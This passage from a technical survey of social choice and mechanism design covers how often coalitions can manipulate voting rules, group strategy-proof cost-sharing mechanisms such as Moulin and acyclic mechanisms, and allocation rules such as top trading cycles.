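These figures are for the case where nobody responds to the coalition. In the example, c's other supporters prefer a to b, and they could cancel the manipulation by voting for a.

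### From powerless to decisive

In *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007) prove the two halves of the threshold under different assumptions. They fix the number of candidates, use a rule that awards points by position, and let $k$ manipulators face $N$ other voters. If $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt N$, the probability that the manipulators can affect the outcome tends to zero. This half requires the other voters to vote independently, but their votes can follow different distributions, as long as no voter's point difference between any two candidates is certain in advance. The manipulators can close a gap proportional to $k$, and the gap that the other voters leave between two candidates has a standard deviation of order $\sqrt N$, so the chance that it is small enough to close is of order $k/\sqrt N$.

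The result for large coalitions requires all the other votes to be drawn from the same distribution. If $k$ is much larger than $\sqrt N$ but still a vanishing share of $N$, the manipulators can almost always choose between the candidates who are tied for the highest expected score. If one candidate alone has the highest expected score, they can almost never change the winner. Suppose each of 10,000 voters supports a with probability 36% and b and c with 32% each. The expected lead is 400 votes, with a standard deviation of about 82. A coalition of 100 would succeed in fewer than one election in a thousand, compared with 89% of elections in the balanced electorate. The square-root threshold therefore applies to elections that are close in expectation. A candidate with a steady lead of a few percentage points is safe from any coalition smaller than a few per cent of the electorate.

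Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extend the threshold to nearly every voting rule in common use. Under a generalised scoring rule, each ballot produces a list of numbers, and the winner depends only on how the totals compare. The class includes instant-runoff voting, where the last-placed candidate drops out in each round and their ballots pass to the next choice. In that case, a ballot's list can record which remaining candidate it would count for after each possible set of eliminations. Under natural assumptions on the distribution of votes, a coalition whose size grows like $n^p$ with $p<1/2$ can manipulate with probability at most of order $n^{p-1/2}$. When $p$ exceeds one half, the probability tends to one.

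Neither paper settles what happens at the threshold itself. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, study coalitions of size $c\sqrt n$ under four assumptions:

- the number of candidates is fixed;
- the rule treats all voters alike;
- votes are independent draws from one distribution that gives every ranking a positive probability;
- every candidate's chance of winning stays above some positive constant.

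The last assumption excludes electorates with a clear favourite. Under these assumptions, the limiting probability that a coalition can change the outcome of a generalised scoring rule rises smoothly from zero to one as $c$ grows, and is strictly between zero and one for every finite positive $c$.

This holds whether we ask if *some* coalition of the given size can change the result or if a *particular* one can, but a particular coalition must be much larger. In the plurality example, only one voter in six ranks the candidates c, b, a, so a group fixed in advance needs about 300 members to contain the 49 such voters needed to overcome an average margin.

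The upper half of the result needs only the four assumptions, but the lower half can fail outside the class of generalised scoring rules. Mossel and colleagues give the example of a rule that numbers the candidates, adds up the numbers of all the voters' favourites, divides the total by the number of candidates, and elects the candidate whose number is the remainder. A single voter can then elect any candidate.

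Many once hoped that manipulation might be too hard to compute, and for several rules, finding a successful joint vote is intractable in the worst case. But for almost all large random elections, Procaccia and Rosenschein can decide whether a coalition can succeed by comparing the number of manipulators with $\sqrt N$ and, for large coalitions, checking which candidates have the highest expected score. In other areas of computer science, the hardest instances often cluster at a sharp transition. The transition here is smooth, which suggests that there may be few hard cases at the threshold either. Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, found the same smooth curve around $\sqrt n$ in experiments with coalitions whose members all vote alike. Larger coalitions also required less computation.

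### Voters are not coin flips

No actual electorate is an impartial culture, because real voters read the same news and belong to the same parties. Pritchard and Wilson concede this but say they chose the model because it produces narrow margins, where manipulation is a danger. The results are very different if every possible tally of rankings is equally likely, which amounts to letting voters influence one another. Margins then typically grow in proportion to the electorate. Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* reports that the probability that some coalition, of whatever size, can manipulate plurality tends to 1 in an impartial culture but to 7/24 in this second model. The second model's limits for other rules are 3/16 for Copeland's, which counts victories in pairwise contests, and about 1/2 for Borda's. Borda's rule therefore looks more vulnerable than plurality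 in the second model, although in an impartial culture manipulating it takes a larger coalition.

Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, avoids committing to one distribution. In this *semi-random* model an adversary picks a distribution for each voter from an allowed set, in whatever way most favours manipulation, and the votes are then drawn independently. Every allowed distribution must give every ranking at least some fixed positive probability. For all generalised scoring rules, the chance that some coalition of at most $B$ voters can manipulate is then at most of order

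$$\min\{B/\sqrt n,\;1\}.$$

For plurality, Borda, instant-runoff voting, Copeland and several other rules, the chance is exactly of this order if some mixture of the allowed distributions is uniform. No individual voter has to be indifferent between the candidates, because two opposed camps of equal size can balance the electorate as evenly as coin flips would. Up to the threshold, each additional manipulator adds about the same amount to the chance of success, as in the first rows of the table. If no allowed mixture comes near a tie, a coalition needs a fixed share of the electorate to have more than an exponentially small chance.

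Making the last-placed candidate win is harder because the coalition must overcome several gaps at once. For rules that award points by position, other than anti-plurality, Xia finds that the probability is of order $(B/\sqrt n)^{m-1}$ for coalitions below the threshold. With three candidates, a coalition of $\sqrt n/10$ voters would have a chance of order 1/100 instead of 1/10.

Xia's model allows voters to differ from one another but still treats their votes as independent. To allow for correlation, Xia adds a second adversary who sees the votes and may alter a fixed share of them. Under the rules just listed, even a single manipulator then has a chance of success that does not shrink as the electorate grows. One percent of a large electorate is far more than $\sqrt n$ voters, so the altered votes can themselves create the near-tie. This is a worst-case result, and it gives no estimate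 of how often correlated voters are so evenly split. The conclusion that coalitions below the threshold hardly ever matter therefore depends on a good deal of independence among the other voters.

### Manipulations that a group can recognise

The frequencies above count every profile at which a coalition could gain if it knew how everyone else would vote. The 31 supporters of c, for example, need to know that b is the stronger challenger and how far behind b is. In *Obvious group manipulations in voting*, Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2026) examine which manipulations remain if the members know one another's preferences but nothing about the outsiders' votes.

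The *option set* of a coalition's joint report is the set of outcomes that are still possible once the coalition has submitted it. Let $T$ be the option set of the truthful report and $F$ that of a misreport. The misreport is an *obvious group manipulation* if at least one of two conditions holds:

- some outcome in $T$ is worse for every member than everything in $F$;
- some outcome in $F$ is better for every member than everything in $T$.

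Suppose three voters use plurality and break ties alphabetically. Voter 1 ranks the candidates b, c, a and voter 2 ranks them c, b, a. If both vote truthfully, the third voter decides the election and can elect candidate a by creating a three-way tie. If both vote for b instead, b is certain to win. They can therefore rule out a, the candidate both like least, without knowing anything about the third voter. Voter 2 may still regret this, since a truthful vote would have elected c if the third voter also supported c.

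Arribillaga and colleagues show that, with three or more alternatives, a coalition's misreport is obvious if and only if, under every rule that gives the coalition the same option sets, all its members gain for some votes by the outsiders. Every group strategy-proof rule is therefore immune to obvious group manipulation. With two alternatives, some rules that are not group strategy-proof are also immune. An example is the rule under which an odd number of voters, at least three, choose between x and y, and y wins when it receives an odd number of votes. Individual voters can often gain by lying, but one outsider can always reverse the result, so no group short of the whole electorate can rule out either alternative.

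A rule is *tops-only* if it depends only on the voters' first choices, as plurality does. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that, with three or more alternatives, a tops-only rule under which every alternative can win is immune to obvious group manipulation only if it is dictatorial. Their proof shows that under an immune rule, the winner's supporters always include a group that can force that outcome by itself. Nobody in this group would join a coalition to replace the winner, so the rule is group strategy-proof, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must be dictatorial. Obvious manipulation by individuals is much easier to prevent. For example, a rule that elects an alternative if every voter names it, and otherwise keeps the status quo, gives no single voter an obvious manipulation.

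Rules that use voters' whole rankings are hardly less open to group manipulation. The *majority criterion* requires that an alternative wins if more than half the voters rank it first. With at least three voters and three alternatives, every rule that meets this criterion has an obvious group manipulation, except possibly when there are exactly four voters and three alternatives. The proof again uses the cycle of the three groups A, B and E. If each group has fewer than half the voters, any two of them form a majority. Whichever alternative wins, two groups both prefer another one and can make it win by ranking it first.

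The argument fails with four voters and three alternatives, because four voters can be divided into three groups only as two, one and one, and the two single voters are not a majority. A fourth alternative allows a longer cycle in which three of the four voters always prefer a change. With four voters and three alternatives, the rule that gives one point for a first place, $t$ points for a second and none for a third is immune exactly when $\tfrac12\le t<\tfrac23$, a range that includes Borda's rule.

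In large electorates, only very large coalitions can recognise a gain. Under the majority criterion, a coalition with fewer than half the voters cannot rule out any outcome, because the other voters form a majority and can elect any alternative. The table gives the smallest coalition with an obvious manipulation for $n\ge3$ voters and at least three alternatives, excluding the case of four voters and three alternatives.

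| Rule | Smallest coalition with an obvious manipulation |
|---|---|
| Any rule meeting the majority criterion, $n$ odd | $(n+1)/2$ |
| Any rule meeting the majority criterion, $n$ even | $n/2$ or $n/2+1$ |
| Plurality | $n/2$, rounded up |
| One voter decides unless all the others agree on another alternative | $n-1$ |

In the plurality election with 10,000 voters, the smallest such coalition has 5,000 members, but a group that knows the other votes usually needs only a few dozen. No efficient, non-dictatorial tops-only rule can withstand larger coalitions than the rule in the last row, but that rule is close to a dictatorship. Median rules offer less protection when voters may hold any preferences. With four or more alternatives, some coalition of half the voters, rounded up, always has an obvious manipulation.

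If efficiency is not required, a voting rule can prevent obvious manipulations even by coalitions of $n-1$ voters. The rule that does this assigns a number to each of the $m$ candidates, adds up the numbers of the voters' favourites, and elects the candidate given by the remainder after dividing by $m$. A single voter who knows the other ballots can elect anyone. But as long as one ballot is unknown, every outcome is possible whatever the other voters do, so no coalition that leaves somebody out can recognise a profitable lie.

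## Which ways of sharing a cost resist groups?

Mechanisms can resist groups more easily when participants share the cost of a service, because each participant cares only about whether they receive it and what they pay. Suppose a provider can connect users to a network. Serving a set $S$ of users costs $C(S)$, and each user $i$ has a private value $v_i$ for the connection. The users submit bids, and the mechanism decides whom to serve and what to charge. A user who gets the service at price $p$ has utility $v_i-p$, and everybody else has utility zero. Researchers usually assume that the mechanism never pays users, never charges them more than they bid, charges nothing to those it does not serve, and serves anyone who bids high enough.

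A mechanism is *budget-balanced* if the payments add up to exactly $C(S)$. It is *efficient* if it maximises welfare, the total value to the users it serves minus the cost of serving them. Green, Kohlberg and Laffont showed in 1976 that no strategy-proof mechanism can always be both.

Giving up budget balance leaves the mechanism open to manipulation by groups. Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, study costs that are *submodular*, meaning that adding a user never costs more when the provider already serves more people. Under the assumptions above, they find essentially only one strategy-proof and efficient mechanism. It sets prices so that each user's gain equals the amount by which their presence raises welfare. In one of their examples, serving either of two users costs 6, serving both costs 8, and each user values service at 5. Serving both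 yields a welfare of 2, and serving only one is not worthwhile, so each user gains 2 and pays 3. The provider loses 2. If both users bid 7, reported welfare is 6 with both served and 1 with only one. Each user then appears to add 5, so each pays 7 − 5 = 2. The provider now loses 4, and both users are strictly better off, so the mechanism is not even weakly group strategy-proof.

### The Moulin mechanism

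The alternative is to give up efficiency. A *cost-sharing method* $\chi$ specifies the share $\chi(i,S)$ that user $i$ pays when the mechanism serves the set $S$. It is *cross-monotonic* if a user's share never rises when others join:

$$\chi(i,S)\;\ge\;\chi(i,T)\quad\text{whenever } i\in S\subseteq T.$$

Moulin turned such methods into a mechanism that works like an auction with rising prices:

1. Start with all the users.
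2. Offer each remaining user their share of the cost of serving everyone who remains.
3. If some user's bid is below their price, remove that user and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, serve all the remaining users at these prices.

Suppose three users split the fixed cost of a service, 12, equally. If they value the service at 7, 6.5 and 3, the price starts at 4 and the third user drops out. The price then rises to 6, which the other two accept. If the values are instead 7, 5 and 3, the third user drops out at 4 and the second at 6. The first would then have to pay the whole 12, so they drop out too. Nobody gets the service, although together the users value it at 15.

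To see why a Moulin mechanism with cross-monotonic shares resists groups, call a set of users affordable if each member's value is at least their share in that set. When everyone is truthful, the mechanism never removes a member of an affordable set, because as long as the whole set remains, cross-monotonicity keeps each member's price at or below their share in the set, and they accept. The mechanism stops at an affordable set, so the set it serves, $S$, contains all other affordable sets.

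Suppose a coalition misreports, the mechanism serves $S'$ instead, and no coalition member loses. Everyone in $S'$ pays at most their true value, outsiders because they bid truthfully and coalition members because truthful bids would have given them at least zero utility. So $S'$ is affordable and lies inside $S$. By cross-monotonicity, users in $S'$ pay at least as much as they would have in $S$. Users in $S$ but not in $S'$ go without a service worth at least its price to them. Nobody gains, so the mechanism is strongly group strategy-proof.

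In the second-price auction, a losing bidder could help the winner by bidding less, without losing anything. In a Moulin mechanism, a user who bids less and drops out can only raise the prices of others. A user can lower those prices by bidding more, but only at a loss. If three users have values of 7, 5 and 3, the third could bid 4 and bring the price down to 4 for everyone, but would then pay 4 for something worth 3. The other two would gain 3 and 1, so they could easily compensate the third user if side payments were possible.

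With submodular costs, cross-monotonic methods always exist. One is to put the users in a fixed order and charge each user the amount they add to the cost of serving those before them. Another is the *Shapley value*, which averages these charges over all possible orders. Both are cross-monotonic because including more users never reduces the set of people ahead of anyone in an order, so it never raises the cost that anyone adds. If the network is a tree, the Shapley value splits the cost of each link equally among the users who need it. In the example with two users, each user's Shapley share is 4. Both accept, the provider breaks even, and no joint misreport can make one of them better off without hurting the other.

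Moulin and Shenker prove that when costs are submodular, every budget-balanced and strongly group strategy-proof mechanism that meets the usual assumptions gives users the same utilities as a Moulin mechanism with cross-monotonic shares. Among these mechanisms, the one based on the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case welfare loss. Economists usually defend the Shapley value as fair, but this result supports it on welfare grounds alone.

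### How much value goes to waste?

Even the smallest worst-case loss can be large. Suppose a service costs 1 however many people use it, and the users' values are just under $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13,\dots,\tfrac1n$. When $k$ users remain, an equal split sets the price at $1/k$, and the user with the lowest value drops out. In the end nobody gets the service. The users' total value is close to

$$H_n=1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n\;\approx\;\ln n+0.58.$$

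With a thousand users this is about 7.5, so they go without a service worth seven and a half times its cost.

No other cross-monotonic division of the cost avoids this loss. If the shares cover the cost, at least one of the $n$ users has a share of $1/n$ or more. If that user's value is just under their share, they drop out, and the same argument applies to the remaining $n-1$ users. The forgone value is again at least about $H_n$. Charging users in a fixed order is far worse, because the first user has to pay the full cost. If everyone's value is just under 1, each user refuses in turn, and the forgone value is almost $n$ times the cost.

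Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009), in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, look for efficiency guarantees that hold whatever the users' values are. They measure the *social cost*, which is the cost of the service plus the total value of the users who go without it. They cannot guarantee a fixed fraction of the attainable welfare, because Feigenbaum and colleagues had shown that, even in very simple problems, a strategy-proof mechanism that roughly balances its budget sometimes serves nobody when positive welfare is attainable. For submodular costs, the Shapley mechanism's social cost is at most $H_k$ times the lowest possible, where $k$ is the number of users served in the efficient outcome.

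In the proof, the users in a set $S$ join one at a time, and the shares that each pays on joining are added up. A method is *$\alpha$-summable* if this total is at most $\alpha\, C(S)$ for every set and every order. In the example, the shares on joining are $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13$ and so on, so $\alpha=H_k$. Suppose the mechanism removes some users whom the efficient outcome would serve. Each of them valued the service at less than the price they refused. If they rejoin the others in the efficient set in reverse order of removal, cross-monotonicity implies that each would pay at least that price. Their total value is therefore at most the sum of the shares on joining, which is at most $\alpha$ times the cost of the efficient outcome. Roughgarden and Sundararajan show that a Moulin mechanism that covers its costs has a social cost at most $\alpha$ times the minimum, and that no smaller factor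 works if all shares are positive.

The factor $H_k$ for the Shapley value follows from a result of Hart and Mas-Colell. If users join one at a time and each pays their Shapley share among the users who have joined so far, the total paid is the same for every order. We can therefore average over random orders. The user who joins in position $\ell$ then pays on average $1/\ell$ of the cost of serving the first $\ell$ users, which is at most $C(S)/\ell$. Summing these bounds over all positions gives the factor $H_k$.

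The guarantee is more reassuring when the service is worth much more than it costs. If the efficient outcome serves 100 users whose total value is ten times the cost, the Shapley mechanism achieves at least 53% of the attainable welfare. The factor is also smaller when costs rise with the number of users. The factor is about 2 for a large group whose cost grows as the square root of its size.

The provider can reduce the loss with a subsidy. If it divides the Shapley shares by about $\sqrt{\log n}$, the social cost falls to order $\sqrt{\log n}$ times the minimum. No Moulin mechanism can guarantee a lower order for all submodular costs, no matter how little of the cost it recovers.

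### When the shares cannot cover the cost

If costs are not submodular, cross-monotonic shares may fail to cover them. *Cost Sharing Schemes* (Immorlica and Sabharwal, 2005) gives an example with three users, where serving any one or two of them costs 1 and serving all three costs 2. If users never pay more in total than the service costs, any two users served alone pay at most 1 together. Cross-monotonic shares do not rise when a third user joins, so each pair still pays at most 1 when all three are served. Adding up the three pairs counts every user twice, so the total payment is at most 1.5, which is less than the cost of 2.

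*Limitations of cross-monotonic cost-sharing schemes* (Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni, 2008) shows how large the shortfall can be in several standard problems. In *set cover*, the provider buys packages, each serving a particular set of users. *Edge cover* is the special case where every package serves two users, and *vertex cover* is the special case where every user belongs to exactly two packages.

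For edge cover, a cross-monotonic method cannot guarantee recovering more than half the cost. Imagine a shop that buys gloves for 1 a pair, with $n$ customers who each need a left glove and $n$ who each need a right one. Serving one customer of each kind costs 1, so on average over all such couples, one kind pays at most $\tfrac12$. Suppose that is the left-glove kind. If the shop serves all the left-glove customers and one right-glove customer, it must buy $n$ pairs. Under cross-monotonicity, each left-glove customer pays no more than if the shop served only them and the right-glove customer. For some choice of the right-glove customer, the left-glove customers therefore pay at most $n/2$ in total. The right-glove customer pays at most 1, so the shop recovers at most $n/2 + 1$ of its cost of $n$, which is little more than half when $n$ is large.

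In *facility location*, the provider pays to open facilities and to connect each user to one, with longer connections costing more. Immorlica and colleagues prove that no cross-monotonic method can guarantee to recover more than a third of the cost, and a method by Pál and Tardos achieves this fraction. The proof uses many large groups of users, placed so that if one user is selected from each group, some facility is close to all the selected users. Serving such a selection costs little more than 1 per user, while serving a whole group costs about 3 per user. Cross-monotonicity keeps the average share in the group close to 1, because each member could also belong to a cheap selection.

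For vertex cover and set cover, the fraction that a cross-monotonic method can guarantee tends to zero as the number of users grows.

### Other mechanisms that resist groups

These limits apply only to Moulin mechanisms. When costs are not submodular, other mechanisms can be strongly group strategy-proof. Suppose serving user 1 costs 4, serving user 2 costs 3, and serving both costs 9. User 1 always pays 4, while user 2 pays 3 if served alone and 5 if served with user 1. These shares cover the cost exactly but are not cross-monotonic.

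A mechanism can offer the service to user 1 first and then offer it to user 2 at a price that depends on user 1's answer. User 2 cannot affect user 1, and user 1 can help user 2 only by going without the service. User 1 loses by doing this if they value the service at more than their price of 4, but not if they value it at exactly 4. To be strongly group strategy-proof, the mechanism must therefore turn user 1 away when the value equals the price, since otherwise user 1 could drop out to help user 2 without losing anything.

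Juarez (2013), in *Group strategyproof cost sharing*, compares two ways of treating users whose value equals their price. Juarez finds that strongly group strategy-proof mechanisms that always serve these users must be cross-monotonic, while those that never serve them form a different class.

Pountourakis and Vidali (2018), in *A complete characterization of group-strategyproof mechanisms of cost-sharing*, describe all strongly group strategy-proof mechanisms that meet the usual assumptions, without fixing the treatment of ties in advance. For two sets of users $L\subseteq U$, let $\chi^*(i,L,U)$ be the lowest share that user $i$ pays in any set that contains $i$ and all of $L$ and lies within $U$. *Fence Monotonicity* imposes three conditions on the shares for every such $L$ and $U$:

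- Some set between $L$ and $U$ gives all its members their lowest shares.
- For each user in $U$ but not in $L$, some set between $L$ and $U$ includes that user and gives all its members outside $L$ their lowest shares.
- If some set $C$ inside $U$ charges one of its members less than $\chi^*$, then one or more users from $L$ who are not in $C$ could join it and each pay their own lowest share.

The name comes from the third condition. In the example with two users, let $L$ consist of user 1. User 2 would pay 3 instead of 5 if the mechanism left user 1 out, but user 1 can always join at their lowest share of 4. If user 1 values the service at more than 4, they therefore "fence off" the outcome user 2 would prefer. If each user's presence raised the other's share, the condition would fail, and no strongly group strategy-proof mechanism could use such shares.

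Pountourakis and Vidali prove that a cost-sharing method can support a strongly group strategy-proof mechanism if and only if it satisfies Fence Monotonicity. The mechanism must also choose the right users. For every profile of bids, exactly one pair of sets $L\subseteq U$ is *stable*, which means that

- everyone in $L$ bids more than their lowest share;
- everyone in $U$ but not in $L$ bids exactly their lowest share;
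- any group that could be added to $U$ has a member who bids less than their lowest share after the addition.

The mechanism must serve everyone in $L$, who strictly gain, and may also serve some of the other users in $U$, who are indifferent. A *valid tie-breaking rule* picks a set between $L$ and $U$ in which everyone pays their lowest share. For example, if user 1 bids 4 and user 2 bids 10, $L$ contains only user 2 and $U$ contains both. User 2 pays the lowest share, 3, only if the mechanism leaves out user 1. Under a Moulin mechanism, serving all of $U$ is always valid, because adding users never raises anyone's share.

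The wider class of mechanisms does not guarantee good cost recovery. Pountourakis and Vidali construct costs for three users that depend on a number $x\ge1$:

| Users served | Cost |
|---|---|
| Any one user | $x$ |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | $1$ |
| 2 and 3 | $x^2+x$ |
| All three | $x^3+x^2+x$ |

No strongly group strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee to recover a fraction $1/x$ of these costs. Since $x$ can be arbitrarily large, no mechanism of this kind can guarantee a fixed positive fraction for all cost functions, even with three users. But when $x$ is above 1, serving users 1 and 2 together costs less than serving either alone. Roughgarden and Sundararajan assume that additional users never reduce the total cost, so the example does not show that recovery must be poor under their assumption.

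A Moulin mechanism only has to remove users one by one, but Pountourakis and Vidali know of no fast general method for finding the stable pair.

### Acyclic mechanisms

A designer who settles for weak group strategy-proofness can recover more of the cost. In *Beyond Moulin Mechanisms*, Mehta, Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2008) propose *acyclic mechanisms*, which make offers to users in a chosen order instead of all at once. As soon as a user refuses, the mechanism removes them and starts a new round.

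In the last example with two users, suppose user 1 has a value of 3 and user 2 a value of 4. A Moulin mechanism would offer them prices of 4 and 5 at the same time. If it removed user 2 first, user 1 would drop out next and nobody would get the service. User 2 could do better by bidding 6, staying in until user 1 drops out, and then paying 3. An acyclic mechanism offers user 1 the price of 4 first. User 1 refuses, the round ends, and in the next round the mechanism offers user 2 the service at 3. User 2 never receives the offer of 5, so they have no reason to overbid.

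For this to work in general, the order must meet two conditions. Removing users who come later than a given user must leave that user's share unchanged, and removing users who receive their offers at the same time as that user must not lower it. The offers that a user actually receives then never fall from one round to the next.

This is enough for weak group strategy-proofness. When a coalition bids falsely, the mechanism runs as it would under truthful bids until some member responds differently to an offer. If that member refuses a price they would truthfully have accepted, they end up with nothing. If they accept a price above their value, they cannot profit, because any later price is at least as high. Either way, this member does not gain. The strong property can still fail, because acyclic mechanisms serve users whose value equals their price. User 1 with a value of exactly 4 could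 therefore drop out to help user 2.

Mehta and colleagues derive acyclic mechanisms from standard optimisation algorithms that compute users' shares along with a solution. The table compares the guarantees of these mechanisms with the best possible guarantees of Moulin mechanisms for $k$ users. One problem in the table is the *Steiner tree* problem, in which the provider connects users to a server through the cheapest network available. Powers of $k$ and logarithms indicate orders of magnitude, and social cost is measured relative to the minimum.

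| Problem | Fraction of cost recovered, Moulin (at most) | Fraction of cost recovered, acyclic (at least) | Social cost, Moulin (at least) | Social cost, acyclic (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | $k^{-1/3}$ | 1/2 | $k^{1/3}$ | $\log k$ |
| Set cover | $k^{-1/2}$ | $1/\log k$ | $k^{1/2}$ | $\log k$ |
| Facility location | 1/3 | 62% | $\log k$ | $\log k$ |
| Steiner tree | 1/2 | 1/2 | $\log^2 k$ | $\log^2 k$ |

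The weaker property therefore helps most in the two covering problems, where cross-monotonic shares recover a vanishing fraction of the cost. It does not help for Steiner trees.

Mechanisms can also be weakly group strategy-proof when each user can buy several goods. *Cost Sharing over Combinatorial Domains* (2019) replaces cross-monotonicity with a refinement suited to mechanisms that proceed in rounds. If users' values and the provider's costs are both submodular and depend only on how many goods or users are involved, the resulting mechanism balances its budget and keeps the social cost within a factor of order $H_n$ of the minimum. Earlier impossibility results rule out a better guarantee.

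## Which object-allocation and matching rules resist groups?

Universities assign dormitory rooms, cities assign public housing and hospitals arrange kidney exchanges without letting anyone pay for a better assignment. As in cost sharing, participants care only about what they receive, but the rule can no longer use prices to deter lying. Groups do coordinate in such settings. Pycia and Ünver (2017), in *Incentive compatible allocation and exchange of discrete resources*, cite evidence that transplant centres and doctors sometimes game the medical system for their patients. A group can often manipulate the assignment only by misreporting together, because its members cannot freely trade afterwards. For example, two students cannot swap rooms without the university's approval.

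In the basic model, each participant receives one object, ranks the objects strictly, and does not care what others receive.

### Top trading cycles

Suppose each participant already owns a house. The *top trading cycles* rule, which Shapley and Scarf attributed to David Gale in 1974, reallocates the houses in rounds:

1. Each remaining participant points to the owner of the remaining house they like best.
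2. Everyone in a cycle takes the house they are pointing to and leaves. A participant who points to themselves forms a cycle alone.
3. The others start a new round.

Every round has a cycle because there are finitely many people, so following the arrows must eventually lead back to someone already visited.

Root and Ahn (2023), in *Local Priority Mechanisms*, give an example with three participants.

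| Participant | Owns | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a, c, b |
| 2 | c | b, a, c |
| 3 | a | a, c, b |

In the first round, participant 3 points to themselves and leaves with house a. Participant 1 also points to 3, and participant 2 points to 1. In the second round, a is gone, so participant 1 points to 2, who still points to 1. They swap, so participant 1 gets c and participant 2 gets b.

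Under top trading cycles, no group can do better by trading its own houses among its members. Suppose a group had a trade in which nobody lost and somebody gained. Among the members whose assignment would change, consider one who left earliest under the rule. This person would need a house that left in an earlier round, so its owner must be in the group. That owner's assignment does not change, so the group must also include the owner of the house they receive, and so on around their cycle. But the members of that cycle already take all its houses, so none is left for the first person. The *core* is the set of allocations that no group can improve on in this way. Roth and Postlewaite showed in 1977 that the top trading cycles allocation is the only one in it.

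### Three equivalent properties

A group could also try to gain by misreporting its preferences. *Maskin monotonicity* helps rule this out. A rule is Maskin monotonic if it still chooses the same allocation whenever preferences change without anyone newly ranking a house above the one they were assigned.

Top trading cycles has this property. When a participant leaves with a house, every house they prefer to it has already gone. The change in preferences doesn't add any houses to that group, so the original cycles can still form in the original order. Some cycles may now form earlier, but the result is the same because the members of a cycle keep pointing to one another until they leave.

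In their paper on constrained allocation, Root and Ahn use a cycle of implications to prove that three conditions on a rule are equivalent: it is strongly group strategy-proof, it is strategy-proof and non-bossy, and it is Maskin monotonic.

- *Strong group strategy-proofness implies non-bossiness.* Suppose participant i can change j's assignment without changing their own. Then j gains either from i's change of report or from its reversal. In one of these two situations, i and j together can manipulate the rule.
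- *Strategy-proofness and non-bossiness imply Maskin monotonicity.* Let preferences change as in the definition, one participant at a time. As with the substitute preferences in the proof for voting rules, a participant whose assignment changed could gain by misreporting under either the old ranking or the new one. Each participant therefore keeps their assignment, and by non-bossiness so does everybody else.
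- *Maskin monotonicity implies strong group strategy-proofness.* Suppose a misreport changes the allocation from $\mu$ to $\nu$ and no coalition member loses. Let each member take their true ranking and move their house in $\nu$ to the top. This profile can again be reached by two routes. No new house rises above anyone's assignment on either, so the rule still chooses $\mu$ if the members switch from the truth and $\nu$ if they switch from their misreports. Hence $\mu=\nu$ and nobody gained.

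Top trading cycles is therefore strongly group strategy-proof. The first step also explains Alva's theorem about pairs. If no individual or pair can manipulate a rule, it is strategy-proof and non-bossy, so by the other two steps no larger coalition can manipulate it either.

In *Domains of social choice functions on which coalition strategy-proofness and Maskin monotonicity*, Takamiya (2006) points out that the equivalence also saves computation. With $n$ participants who each have at most $c$ possible preferences, checking every coalition directly takes up to about $2^nc^{2n}$ comparisons, while checking Maskin monotonicity takes about $nc^{n+1}$. For three participants and three houses, the direct check comes to 373,248 comparisons and the monotonicity check to 3,888.

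### When houses are identical

The equivalence between group strategy-proofness and non-bossiness fails if some houses are identical. Klaus (2026), in *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses*, shows this with three participants. Suppose participants 1 and 2 own identical small rooms and participant 3 owns a large one. Everyone keeps their room, with two exceptions:

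- If only participant 1 reports preferring a large room, 1 and 3 swap.
- If participants 1 and 2 both do and 3 does not, 1 gets 2's room, 2 gets 3's and 3 gets 1's.

This rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy. Suppose only participant 2 prefers a large room. If everyone is truthful, nobody moves. If participant 1 also claims to want a large room, participant 1 moves into a room identical to their own and participant 2 gets the large one. Participant 1 has helped participant 2 without being worse off, so the rule is not strongly group strategy-proof. Non-bossiness does not rule this out, because participant 1's assignment has formally changed.

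A rule can also be bossy even though no group can gain by misreporting. For example, suppose participants 1 and 2 swap their identical rooms whenever participant 3 reports preferring a small room, and nobody else ever moves. Klaus restores the equivalence with *welfare non-bossiness*, which requires that nobody can change another person's welfare without changing their own.

Sandholtz and Tai showed in 2026 that top trading cycles remains efficient and strongly group strategy-proof if each participant breaks ties between identical houses in a fixed order. But no rule has both properties if participants may be indifferent between any objects, according to a 2002 result by Ehlers that Pycia and Ünver cite.

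### Owners, heirs and brokers

Dormitory rooms usually have no owners at the start. The simplest way to allocate them is a *serial dictatorship*, in which participants choose one after another in a fixed order. No group can manipulate it, because each participant's report affects later participants only by determining which object that participant takes.

*Strategyproof Assignment by Hierarchical Exchange* (Pápai, 2000) studies a family of rules that assign ownership of the objects and then let participants trade. One participant may own several objects at first. When that participant leaves with one object, the rest pass to heirs. The rule specifies in advance how heirs are chosen, and the choice may depend on the assignments made so far. Trading then continues as in top trading cycles. If one participant owns everything at first and a fixed heir inherits all that remains at each step, the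 result is a serial dictatorship.

Pápai proves that the hierarchical exchange rules are exactly those that are strongly group strategy-proof, efficient and *reallocation-proof*. A rule is reallocation-proof if no pair can benefit by misreporting and then swapping what they receive, when neither member could have changed their own assignment by misreporting alone. Pycia and Ünver note that no efficient and strongly group strategy-proof rule could meet this condition if it covered every pair that could gain from a swap.

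If reallocation-proofness is not required, participants can control objects in another way. In Pycia and Ünver's *trading cycles*, a participant may be an object's *broker* instead of its owner. A broker can trade the object for another but cannot point to it. Suppose participant 1 owns a, participant 2 owns b, and participant 3 brokers c. All three like c best, and participant 3 likes a second best. Participants 1 and 2 point to 3, who has to point to a's owner, participant 1. So 1 gets c, 3 gets a, and 2 keeps b. If participant 3 had owned c, they would have kept it.

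The outcome is still efficient, because a broker misses out on their favourite object only if somebody else wants it. Pycia and Ünver prove that trading cycles rules are the only efficient and strongly group strategy-proof rules for this problem. They also give an example in which a rule with one broker distributes objects more equally than any hierarchical exchange rule.

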